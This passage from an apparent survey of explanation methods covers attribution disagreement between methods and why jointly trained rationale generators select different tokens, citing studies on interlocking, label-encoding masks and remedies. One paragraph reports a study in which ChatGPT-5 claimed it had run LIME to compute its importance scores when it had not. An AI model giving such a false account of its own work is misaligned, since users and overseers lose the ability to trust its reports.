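Kamp and colleagues asked how much of the disagreement depends on $k$. They trained ten DistilBERT models, each with a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and kept the model whose explanations differed least from the other nine models'. They applied six explanation methods to it, including LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and Partition SHAP, another way to approximate SHAP scores.

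LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially at small $k$. Pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient × input agreed least, but their agreement increased with $k$. On AG News, by contrast, the gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The two studies used different models, tasks and approximations of SHAP, so the ranking of pairs probably doesn't carry over between settings.

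A fixed $k$ can cut between two tokens with almost equal scores, or include tokens that hardly matter. Kamp and colleagues therefore chose the number of tokens separately for each method and input. Their rule selects every peak, meaning a token that scores higher than both of its neighbours in the sentence and higher than the sentence average. Suppose "with excellent location" in the hotel review has scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Only "excellent" is a peak, so the rule leaves out "location" even if 0.5 is among the highest scores in the review. It can still select a token with a lower score elsewhere if that token is a peak.

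The rule selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, compared with about four that human annotators highlighted. It improved agreement mainly for two methods, and only in comparison with small fixed values of $k$:

| Gain in agreement@k over a fixed $k$ of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
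| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no gain above five tokens. Kamp and colleagues describe these scores as sums over pairs of methods, which would make the gain for a typical pair even smaller.

Chance could account for some of this improvement, because larger masks overlap more. On a sentence of 21 tokens, two random masks of four tokens have an expected agreement@k of about 0.55, while random masks of 4.5 and 7.3 tokens reach about 0.58. That difference is larger than the gain for integrated gradients over a fixed $k$ of 4. The rule is still useful for setting $k$ when nobody has annotated the data, but these results don't show that the methods agree much better about which tokens matter.

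### Scores that measure different quantities

Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a sentiment model's output depends on two words of the hotel review as follows:

$$f(t, \ell) = 1 - e^{-5t} + 0.3\,\ell.$$

Here $t$ stands for "terrific" and $\ell$ for "location". Each is 1 when the word is present and 0 when a blank replaces it, and the model also accepts values in between.

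| Score | "terrific" | "location" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual text | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Drop in output when the word is removed | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank text | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The gradient ranks "location" first and removal ranks "terrific" first, and both are correct. The effect of "terrific" has levelled off, so weakening the word slightly changes almost nothing, while removing it eliminates most of the output. The gradient is the method to use for predicting how the model would react to a slight change, while removal is better for finding what the positive label depends on.

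Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most of the reported disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, not in their quality. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient × input and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation measure a contribution relative to a fixed reference, usually zero. Integrated gradients and similar methods use a reference that the user chooses. The fourth group, based on Shapley values, compares the prediction with the average prediction.

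They demonstrate this on simulated tabular data, with a network trained to predict $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, then for a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, gradients score both features 1. Gradient × input gives 1 and 2, so $X_2$ ranks first. Integrated gradients with the average case as the reference give 1 and 0, because $X_2$ is at its average, so $X_1$ ranks first.

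The grouping fits Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, while pairs that took one method from each group disagreed strongly. The grouping fits their text results less well, because gradients and gradient × input were among the pairs that agreed better, even though they belong to different groups.

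### When is disagreement informative?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among the input features. Sarpong and Commey make the general argument that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference, the same treatment of absent features, and the other choices that define importance. Anyone comparing two methods should also check that both explain the same output. For example, in a model that sorts news into four topics, features can rank differently for the raw "sports" score than for the "sports" probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other three topics.

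Their example of how the reference affects the scores is a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. In text, the inputs could be the words "must" and "see", if the model treats them as praise only when they occur together. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½ when the reference is a blank text. If the reference already contains "must", the method gives "must" 0 and "see" 1, because only "see" was added.

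How a method handles removed words matters just as much. If it replaces "must" with a blank, the output falls from 1 to 0. But if "must" comes before "see" in every training text, a method that fills the gap with whatever usually appears there will put "must" back, and removing the word will appear to have no effect.

Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or pieces of words. They then recommend comparing the methods' references and treatment of absence, and estimating each method's numerical error by running it with a larger budget. They recommend reporting a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks. By this standard, most published comparisons between gradients and KernelSHAP don't show that either method is wrong.

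Standardising the scores makes their scales comparable, but the methods still measure different things. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), for instance, keeps the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores from each of five methods and compares the sets by Jaccard overlap. Even after this step, a gradient still measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the input.

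Taken literally, the principle seems too strong. The gap between 0.03 and 0.99 for "terrific" comes from two different measurements, yet it shows that the model's response to the word has levelled off. Also, two methods that share every choice will often be the same method, so any remaining difference may be numerical error. A more defensible version is that disagreement between methods with different definitions is no evidence that either has failed.

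Differences in how methods define importance don't justify every disagreement between them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines preferences that may belong to the method, such as a tendency to give the top score to certain positions or to punctuation. It compares gradients with integrated gradients on classifiers built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. If a method ranks commas highly, the model may depend on them, or the method may be missing the model's use of other words. Comparing two methods can't settle which is true. That requires testing the model itself, for example on texts without the commas.

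### When a language model marks the words itself

Users can ask a chatbot which words decided its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested this with four openly available language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about the climate. For the first two tasks, the researchers asked a model for the decisive words only if it had answered correctly.

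Agreement with human annotators was highest on the English film sentences, where kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On the news articles, which average 945 tokens, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the model and which sign of forced labour was considered. On the climate claims it was 0.12 to 0.24, but the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.36.

Brandl and Eberle compared the words the models marked with those selected by two attribution methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. On the news articles, the attributions often favoured structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, as well as news agency names, dates and places. Function words and other very common words made up 12–25% of the top attributed tokens, compared with 35–38% of the words the models marked. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ in the types of token they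 select.

Masking the words that the models themselves marked lowered the probability of the correct answer faster than masking the attributed tokens did, but the test favored the marked words. The marks had no order, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order that lowered the probability fastest, whereas they masked the attributed tokens in order of their scores. Masking the marked words in random order had a weaker effect. The result shows that the marked set contains influential words, but not that the model can identify which of them matter most.

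*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable conclusion for ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera or a restaurant, so the inputs were short text fields instead of running text. They scored the importance of each field or word as they answered. The paper compares three prompts: a plain request, one with ten worked examples, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

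The rankings depended heavily on the prompt. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's correlation between the rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. These figures are for whole fields, and the results for single words were very similar. But a new prompt also changes the model's input and may change how the model reaches its answer, so some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in what the answer depended on.

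To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features step by step and measured how well the model still matched records. They reported the area under the F1 curve, where a smaller area means the removed features mattered more. The area was between 0.13 and 0.31 for the models' own word scores and below 0.1 for two attribution methods that work by altering the input. The test suits those two methods because they find important features in much the same way as the test checks them. Brandl and Eberle used a different kind of attribution method, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

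The researchers also asked the models how they had computed their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME, with formulas, although it had not run LIME. In several answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on comparing fields, and Llama's descriptions changed from one record to the next.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations by how well they help predict a model's answers instead of by their overlap. They gave one language model an explanation of another model's answer and measured how much this improved its predictions of the other model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the top token from an attribution method changed the share of exact predictions by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Quoting the top sentence added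 10 to 17 points, and providing the predicted model's step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24. Much of the gain from reasoning comes from general information about the passage, because Llama's reasoning added 24 points for predicting Llama and still added 18 on average for predicting other models.

There is less evidence on how well repeated samples from one model agree when the prompt stays the same. Teofili and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, with the models set to choose their most likely output, and their summary measures varied by less than 5%. Those measures are averages over whole datasets, so they can stay constant even if the marked words change. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares two runs of the same language model more directly, although the model was extracting information from court judgments rather than explaining predictions. The runs agreed on the legal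 issues in a judgment with an F1 of 78%, and on the laws cited for the issues they shared with an F1 of 73%. Two human experts reached 88% and 97%.

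## Why can generators trained on the same data select different tokens?

The training objective of selective rationalization scored run A's mask and run B's mask equally on the hotel review. Many texts repeat their evidence as this review does, so generators can select different tokens. Because the generator and the predictor train together, runs can also select different tokens when one set is clearly better than another, or when the selected tokens have nothing to do with the label.

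### An early choice that reinforces itself

The predictor learns only from the tokens that the generator selects. If the generator happens to start with poor tokens, the predictor gets good at reading those and stays bad at reading the rest. Switching to better tokens would then raise the loss, so the generator keeps its choice. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with texts of two sentences, from which the generator selects one. Sentence 1 is the better guide to the label. Both networks receive the same payoff, which is the loss with a minus sign:

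| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1, when both networks use sentence 1. But −2 is also an equilibrium, because the networks can improve on it only by changing together. If only the generator moves to sentence 1, the payoff falls to −10, and if only the predictor refits to sentence 1, it falls to −20.

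The paper also proves a general result about the loss. Let $\pi$ be the generator's selection policy, meaning the probabilities with which it selects each sentence, and let $L^*(\pi)$ be the loss with the best possible predictor for that policy. Then $L^*$ is concave: for any two policies and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$L^*\big(\beta\pi^{(1)} + (1-\beta)\pi^{(2)}\big) \ge \beta L^*(\pi^{(1)}) + (1-\beta)L^*(\pi^{(2)}).$$

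For any fixed predictor, the expected loss under a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its losses under each. A single predictor serving both policies can't do better than two predictors that each specialise in one, so the lowest achievable loss is a concave function of the policy. A concave function is lowest at the edges of its range, where the generator always selects the same sentence, and more than one edge can be a local minimum.

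The payoff table shows how this can trap a generator. Suppose the two predictors in the table are the only ones available, and the generator selects sentence 1 with probability $\pi_1$. The expected loss is $20 - 19\pi_1$ with the first predictor and $2 + 8\pi_1$ with the second. The lower of these two lines rises from 2 at $\pi_1 = 0$ to 7.3 at $\pi_1 = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $\pi_1 = 1$. A generator that starts at $\pi_1 = 0.5$ is below the peak at $2/3$, so training pushes it towards the worse sentence. With another seed, it might start at 0.7 and end up selecting the better one.

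Concavity alone doesn't guarantee a trap, since a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could reach a loss of 1 on sentence 1 and a loss of 2 on sentence 2, the expected loss would be $2 - \pi_1$, which falls steadily as $\pi_1$ rises to 1 and the generator settles on sentence 1, the better choice. Interlocking therefore requires a predictor that can't predict well from both sentences, or hasn't yet learned to.

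Under interlocking, two runs with different seeds should select the same sentence if they reach the same equilibrium and share no tokens otherwise. If 80% of seeds end at sentence 1 and the rest at sentence 2, two seeds agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The average fraction of shared tokens is then also 0.68, although the fraction for each pair is either 0 or 1.

The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the generator's selection probability. This predictor can keep learning about sentences that the generator rarely selects. The generator trains on the second predictor's loss, plus a penalty for differences between the two predictors' outputs. Under assumptions that are hard to check for real networks, the second predictor's loss is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima. A2R discards the second predictor after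 training, so the final prediction uses only the selected tokens.

To test A2R, the researchers induced interlocking in systems that select one sentence from each beer review. In one experiment, they first trained the predictor for several epochs (passes through the data) only on opening sentences. These usually describe the beer's appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate. In the other experiment, they started each training review with a punctuation mark that matched the label 70% to 80% of the time. The table gives some of the results, with F1 measured against human annotations.

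| Task and manipulation | First sentence selected: standard | First sentence selected: A2R | F1: standard | F1: A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 epochs on opening sentences | 14.5% | 10.4% | 61.5% | 69.2% |
| Aroma, 20 epochs | 80.5% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 46.3% |
| Palate, 10 epochs | 63.9% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 45.5% |
| Palate, 20 epochs | 100.0% | 97.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Aroma, mark matches 70% of labels | 12.6% | 12.2% | 63.4% | 69.0% |
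| Aroma, mark matches 80% | 99.9% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 53.2% |
| Palate, mark matches 70% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 47.3% | 50.1% |
| Palate, mark matches 75% | 100.0% | 22.0% | 0.6% | 47.9% |

On palate, the standard system jumped from 24% to 100% after a small change in how often the mark matches the label. We would expect such a jump near a tipping point between two equilibria, where the seed could decide which one a run reaches. This kind of shift is hard to detect from accuracy. On aroma, the standard system was right 84.7% of the time when the mark matched 70% of labels and 83.3% when it matched 80%, although at 80% it nearly always selected the wrong sentence.

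A2R failed on palate after 20 epochs of misleading training. The researchers then removed the penalty that ties the two predictors together, which in theory should prevent interlocking, but the system still selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover. On unaltered reviews, A2R raised F1 by 4.1 points for aroma and 7.0 for palate, but only 0.1 for appearance, where they saw no sign of severe interlocking. If A2R helps more runs reach the better equilibrium, masks from different seeds should also agree more, but the paper compares masks only with human annotations.

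### Masks that encode the label

An interlocked generator still selects tokens that help to predict the label, but predictions can be accurate even without such tokens. The generator reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg's test on film reviews showed that masks can carry such information.

Suppose two runs, C and D, each select one token per review, and both generators can classify every review correctly. Run C selects the first token of a positive review and the last token of a negative one, while run D does the reverse.

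| | Positive: "Great hotel … is wonderful." | Negative: "The room was dirty." |
|---|---|---|
| Run C selects | "Great" | the full stop |
| Run D selects | the full stop | "The" |

Each predictor only needs to detect whether the token is at the start or the end, which it can do because blanks keep the other positions in place. Both runs are right every time, and their masks never overlap. If run C's predictor received run D's masks, it would be wrong every time.

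*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that such codes can be the best solution to the training objective. The result applies when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the penalty rises with every feature selected. The optimal solution then selects at most one feature per input, regardless of that feature's content. If the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities.

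The overlap between two runs depends on how many codes share the lowest penalty. If only length were penalized, any two positions would work as well as the first and the last. Runs that settled on positions at random would then overlap no more than random masks, with an average kappa of about 0. The usual penalty on fragmentation favors the codes of runs C and D, because selecting a token at either end of the text causes one switch between selected and unselected tokens, and selecting one anywhere else causes two. If seeds reach these two codes equally often, half of all pairs of runs agree completely and half share no tokens, which looks just like interlocking.

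A predictor that never trained with either generator can distinguish interlocking from a pure code. Jethani and colleagues train an evaluation model on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Since these masks don't depend on the input, the model can't learn a code from them. It should predict better than chance from an interlocked generator's tokens, but not from a pure code.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from images. L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. Given the same pixels, the evaluation model was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluation model.

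Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy, which trains the predictor on random masks and trains the selector using that predictor. On the digits, REAL-X had an accuracy of 93.8%, and the evaluation model reached 86.7% from REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists compared X-ray explanations from four methods and almost always ranked REAL-X's first.

This approach may not carry over to text. In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu, Deng and colleagues trained a predictor on random selections from beer reviews and then trained a generator against it, and the system didn't work at all. Annotators had marked only about 18% of the tokens as relevant, so a random selection was mostly noise. REAL-X gives its predictor half of the input each time, which may partly explain the different result. The same problem could affect experiments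 that isolate the generator's seed by training several generators against one frozen predictor, if that predictor is trained on random masks.

### A mask that hides the decisive feature

A code can also replace just one part of the evidence. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study "switch features", which matter only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature therefore matters every day, but a generator can leave it out on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The predictions stay equally accurate and the masks select fewer features, so this solution scores better on the training objective than the correct one.

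Two seeds could use the blank in opposite ways:

| | Cold day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Blank means "warm" | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | coffee, iced coffee, iced tea |
| Blank means "cold" | coffee, hot chocolate | temperature, coffee, iced coffee, iced tea |

The two runs disagree every day about the feature that determines which of the others matter, even though their Jaccard overlap looks high, at 0.67 on cold days and 0.75 on warm ones. An average over features can hide this kind of disagreement, so it would be worth checking agreement on each type of token separately.

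A switch feature determines which formula produces the label, depending on the range its value falls in. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a system can leave out a switch feature at least as often as its value falls in the most common range, without losing accuracy. They tested this on simulated tables where the sign of one feature was the switch. Each sign was equally likely, so the system could leave the feature out at least half the time. L2X identified it as important about 58% of the time, and INVASE, another jointly trained method, about 51%. In one set of runs with slightly correlated features, INVASE identified the switch only 6% of the time. REAL-X always found it in the main test.

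The paper's own method, also called Hide&Seek, found the switch 100% of the time in the median run. It replaces hidden features with random values from other rows of the table, so the predictor has no blanks to interpret. It also starts with almost no penalty on mask size and raises the penalty during training, so that the networks learn to predict accurately before they learn to keep the mask small.

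The guarantee against codes holds only if each replacement fits the features that remain visible. Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently, and Ellinson and colleagues argue that a predictor would have to learn how the features normally go together before it could detect the replacements. That may be enough protection for tables, and they found no leakage even with strongly correlated features. But they didn't test the method on text, where a random word in the middle of a sentence is easy to spot and a predictor built on BERT has already learned a good deal about which words fit together.

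### Correlations that selection creates

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues explain how two networks could start using a code by accident. A token can be unrelated to the label in the data but still be related to it among the tokens that a particular generator selects.

Suppose that every review contains a comma and a full stop, and half of the reviews are positive. An untrained generator selects one of the two marks. Its weights are random, but its choice still depends on the text, and positive and negative texts differ, so it might select the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. A predictor that treats full stops as positive and commas as negative is then right 55% of the time. Training then pushes the generator to select full stops more often in positive reviews, which makes the predictor's rule more accurate and reinforces the generator's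 preference. With another random seed, the proportions might start at 45% and 55%, and the same process would make full stops indicate negative reviews.

To test whether selection alone can create such a correlation, Liu and colleagues trained a generator to keep about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for accurate predictions. Its selections were close to random. A predictor trained on them still reached about 95% accuracy on the aroma labels, making it almost as accurate as one trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time on the same selections, so they seem to have contained little real sentiment.

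The 95% is accuracy on the training reviews, and it didn't carry over to validation reviews. Much of it could therefore be memorisation, since a working code would also succeed on new texts. The 58% may be too low, because the full-text predictor wasn't trained on texts with 90% of the tokens missing. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can learn something from meaningless selections, but not that the feedback between the two networks usually produces a code.

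If only part of each mask comes from accidental correlations, generators trained with different seeds should share a core of relevant tokens and differ in the rest. Suppose two runs each select 10 of 100 tokens, including the same 6 relevant ones, and pick the other 4 at random from the remaining tokens. They would share about 6.2 tokens on average, for a kappa of 0.57. Overlap should fall as irrelevant tokens make up more of each mask, reaching chance level when the masks contain no relevant tokens.

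Liu and colleagues' remedy, called A2I, adds a third network, the attacker, which selects tokens that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor also learns to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects, so it stops treating full stops as positive. Genuine praise is harder to exploit because many negative reviews contain none. Some do contain it, but Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor will still give genuine praise at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, provided that such praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

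Against a standard system, the attacker usually succeeded in reversing the label. With A2I, it succeeded about half of the time, no better than guessing. F1 against human annotations rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. But Liu and colleagues used the same seed for all of their text experiments, arguing that consistent gains across many settings can't be due to chance. These experiments therefore don't show whether A2I makes generators trained with different seeds select the same tokens.

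### Generators that settle too early

Liu, Deng and colleagues tracked a standard system as it trained on beer appearance, with masks that selected about 20% of the tokens. After about 100 epochs, the masks differed by only about 4% from one training step to the next, or roughly two replaced tokens in a text of 256. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95 between successive versions of the same generator. From then on, the rationales and the accuracy on new reviews stopped improving, while accuracy on the training reviews kept rising.

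They explain this by splitting the loss for a candidate rationale $Z$ into two parts:

$$H_c(Y, \hat Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y \mid Z)\big).$$

The first part measures how uncertain the label $Y$ remains once $Z$ is known, and the second measures how far the predictor's output $\hat Y$ is from the best possible prediction from $Z$. The generator should minimise only the first part, but its feedback contains both. Once the generator selects from a small region, the predictor stops training on anything else, so a better rationale can score badly only because the predictor has had little training on it.

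As evidence, they fed human-annotated rationales from hotel reviews to the trained predictor, which was sometimes less accurate with these than with the generator's own selections. This may be because the human rationales were unfamiliar to the predictor, or because it had learned to rely on a code in the pattern of selected tokens, which human annotators don't follow.

If a generator's token selection settles early in training, saved versions of a single run should agree almost perfectly late in training, however much runs with different seeds disagree. Stability within a run is therefore not evidence that separate runs agree. Random differences should also matter more when they occur early, so two runs that share their first 100 epochs and then see the data in different orders should overlap much more than two runs that differ from the start.

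The proposed remedy replaces a random 30% of the selected tokens with unselected ones during training, so that the predictor also learns from nearby alternatives. The table shows mean F1 against human annotations, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Standard system | A2I | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 72.0 ± 1.5 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 67.6 ± 2.5 | 70.0 ± 3.1 |
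| Beer palate | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 55.8 ± 4.1 | 59.9 ± 4.7 |
| Hotel location | 52.6 ± 1.9 | 53.1 ± 2.2 | 56.1 ± 0.4 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 48.0 ± 0.6 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 36.5 ± 0.7 | 38.3 ± 0.7 |

The standard system's deviation of 10.4 points on aroma suggests that some of its runs found much worse rationales than others, as we would expect from interlocking. Both remedies reduce this spread considerably on aroma, but neither does on palate. Even a small deviation doesn't prove that runs select the same tokens. The table also shows that relying on one seed is risky, since A2I gained 13.6 points on hotel service in its original single-seed test but only 0.3 here. The two tests used different densities, so chance may not explain the whole gap.

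In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025) replace joint gradient training with a genetic algorithm. Their system, GenSPP, starts with a population of generators with random weights. It keeps each generator fixed while training a predictor for it from scratch, so no generator benefits from a predictor that has already adapted to an earlier choice of tokens. It then scores each pair on prediction and on the length and fragmentation of the masks. High-scoring generators are more likely to pass their weights on to the next round, where the system mixes weights from pairs of generators and changes some at random. Ruggeri and Signorelli report better rationales than several competing systems, at similar accuracy, on artificial data and on a hate speech dataset.

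This procedure removes the cause of interlocking, but a new predictor can still learn a code from scratch. Jethani and colleagues point out the same weakness in an evaluation method that retrains the predictor on masked inputs. GenSPP would give excellent scores to the generators of both run C and run D, and because its search is random, the one it returns could depend on the seed.

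## How much do rationales from separately trained generators overlap?

If interlocking and codes are common, some pairs of runs should agree almost perfectly while others share hardly any tokens. In principle, this is simple to check by training one system from several seeds and comparing the masks, but no published study appears to report the token overlap between generators that each learned with their own predictor. Most papers compare each run only with human annotations, and the few that compare runs with each other measure something slightly different.

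*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), for example, trains models from three seeds and reports Fleiss' kappa for their predicted labels, which were more stable for BERT than for Pythia. Runs A and B of the hotel review would agree perfectly by this measure. Fleiss' kappa would also suit masks from several runs, but the paper doesn't apply it to them.

### Systems that select one sentence

In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) compare the rationales of two separately trained systems. Both split a document into sentences and use BERT to predict the label from each sentence alone. The most confident prediction becomes the output and its sentence becomes the rationale, so one network serves as both generator and predictor. One system learned from labels only, and the other also learned from evidence that people had marked.

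On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim, the best models of the two versions gave the same label in 93.8% of cases. In 86% of those cases, they also selected the same sentence. For an article of ten sentences, this would be a kappa of 0.84. But the two models had different training objectives as well as separate training runs, so we can't infer from the 86% how often two seeds of the same version would agree.

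For MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, Glockner and colleagues list three seeds of the version trained on labels only.

| Run | Label accuracy | Selected sentence is in the human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Run 1 selected an annotated sentence 53.1% of the time and run 2 never did, so they could have selected the same sentence in at most 46.9% of cases. For runs 2 and 3, the limit is 49.3%. Runs 1 and 3 could have agreed in up to 97.6% of cases. They could also have never agreed, because every human rationale in MultiRC has at least two sentences and each run picks only one, so both runs could pick annotated sentences without picking the same one.

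A precision of exactly zero is odd, since even random selection would sometimes pick an annotated sentence. The system can also select no sentences and answer from the question alone, and run 2 may have done this. Its low accuracy is at least a warning sign, which the interlocked systems on beer reviews often lacked.

If two runs' masks and the human mask all select the same number of tokens, the fraction of selected tokens that the two runs share is at most one minus the difference between their F1 scores against the human mask. If these scores vary widely across runs, some runs must therefore select different tokens, but runs with similar scores can also select different tokens.

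### One generator, slightly different sentences

Some disagreement occurs even without retraining. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained two systems on sentences from film reviews. One follows the design of Lei and colleagues, and the other gives each word a selection weight between 0 and 1. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a word of similar meaning and kept only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same.

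The selection changed in 23% of cases for the first system and 34% for the second. For the second system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more positions away. Most of these changes were small, though. The second system selected about four words per sentence and changed its decision on 0.43 words on average, so the F1 between its masks before and after the replacement was roughly 0.95. This would be a useful reference value for a study of seeds, because two generators that differed by this amount would differ no more than one generator does when a single word is replaced with a synonym.

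### Why papers report agreement with people

The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) measures agreement with human masks by token-level F1 and by a more lenient score that counts a selected span as correct if it overlaps enough with an annotated one. It also notes that human rationales are generally enough to justify the label but may not include all the evidence. A run can therefore lose points for selecting good evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

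Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, report the usual mean and standard deviation over five seeds. During training they replace less important words in the rationale with random ones, which makes it harder for the two networks to develop a code. On film reviews this raised F1 against human annotations from 36.4 to 38.6 and reduced its standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.6. The runs matched the annotations more consistently, but they may not have selected more similar tokens, since two masks can each match 39% of an annotation and have no token in common.

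### Five seeds, joint training and a pipeline

Jain and colleagues instead report the spread in label prediction scores. They compared their own pipeline, FRESH, which trains the scoring model and the final classifier separately, with the joint training of Lei and colleagues. The table shows macro F1 for the labels (the average of the F1 scores for each class), with the lowest and highest of five seeds. Both systems selected individual tokens, and FRESH scored them by attention.

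| Dataset | Joint training | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Medical abstracts (Evidence Inference) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) |
| Full film reviews | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

Joint training was much less predictable on the film sentences, where the worst seed did no better than guessing. Another jointly trained system, by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, scored between 0.18 and 0.78 on AG News. The paper reports a mean of 0.77, but five scores with that range can't average more than 0.66, so at least some of the "means" may be medians.

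These ranges don't measure how much the rationales vary, because the scores don't depend on the selected tokens in any simple way. Two generators with identical masks could score 0.47 and 0.84 if one of the predictors had trained badly. Conversely, runs C and D, whose generators encoded the label in the position of a single token, were both right every time but never selected the same token.

The joint systems also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues imposed a fixed rationale length at test time. This would complicate a comparison of masks, because learning to select everything does little to teach a generator which fifth of the text matters most. Two such generators could easily select different fifths.

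Research on attribution allows a rough guess at the overlap for the pipeline. Its masks are the tokens with the highest attribution scores in a trained classifier, so if each run retrains that classifier, the overlap between seeds is the overlap between attributions after retraining. Zafar and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.75 for gradients in similar classifiers. The pipeline can also use gradients and, like those classifiers, trained only the top layers of its pretrained encoder. This guess doesn't extend to joint training, where there is no finished classifier for the generator to match.

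### Three generators with one predictor

In *MGR*, Liu and colleagues train three generators at once, each starting from its own random weights. Each generator takes the full text as input and passes its rationale to a shared predictor, which makes a separate prediction from each rationale. Training minimises the average of the three losses. After training, the researchers use only the first generator.

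Part of the purpose is to prevent the system from settling on the wrong passage. A beer that tastes good usually smells good too, so a comment about taste helps to predict the rating for aroma. Suppose each review has one passage about the rated aspect and another about a correlated one, and each of $n$ generators independently starts on the right passage with probability $P$. If $k$ generators start there, and $\alpha$ is the degree to which the predictor is fitted to the right passage, the predictor's payoff changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

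$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \alpha} = (a-b)(2k-n),$$

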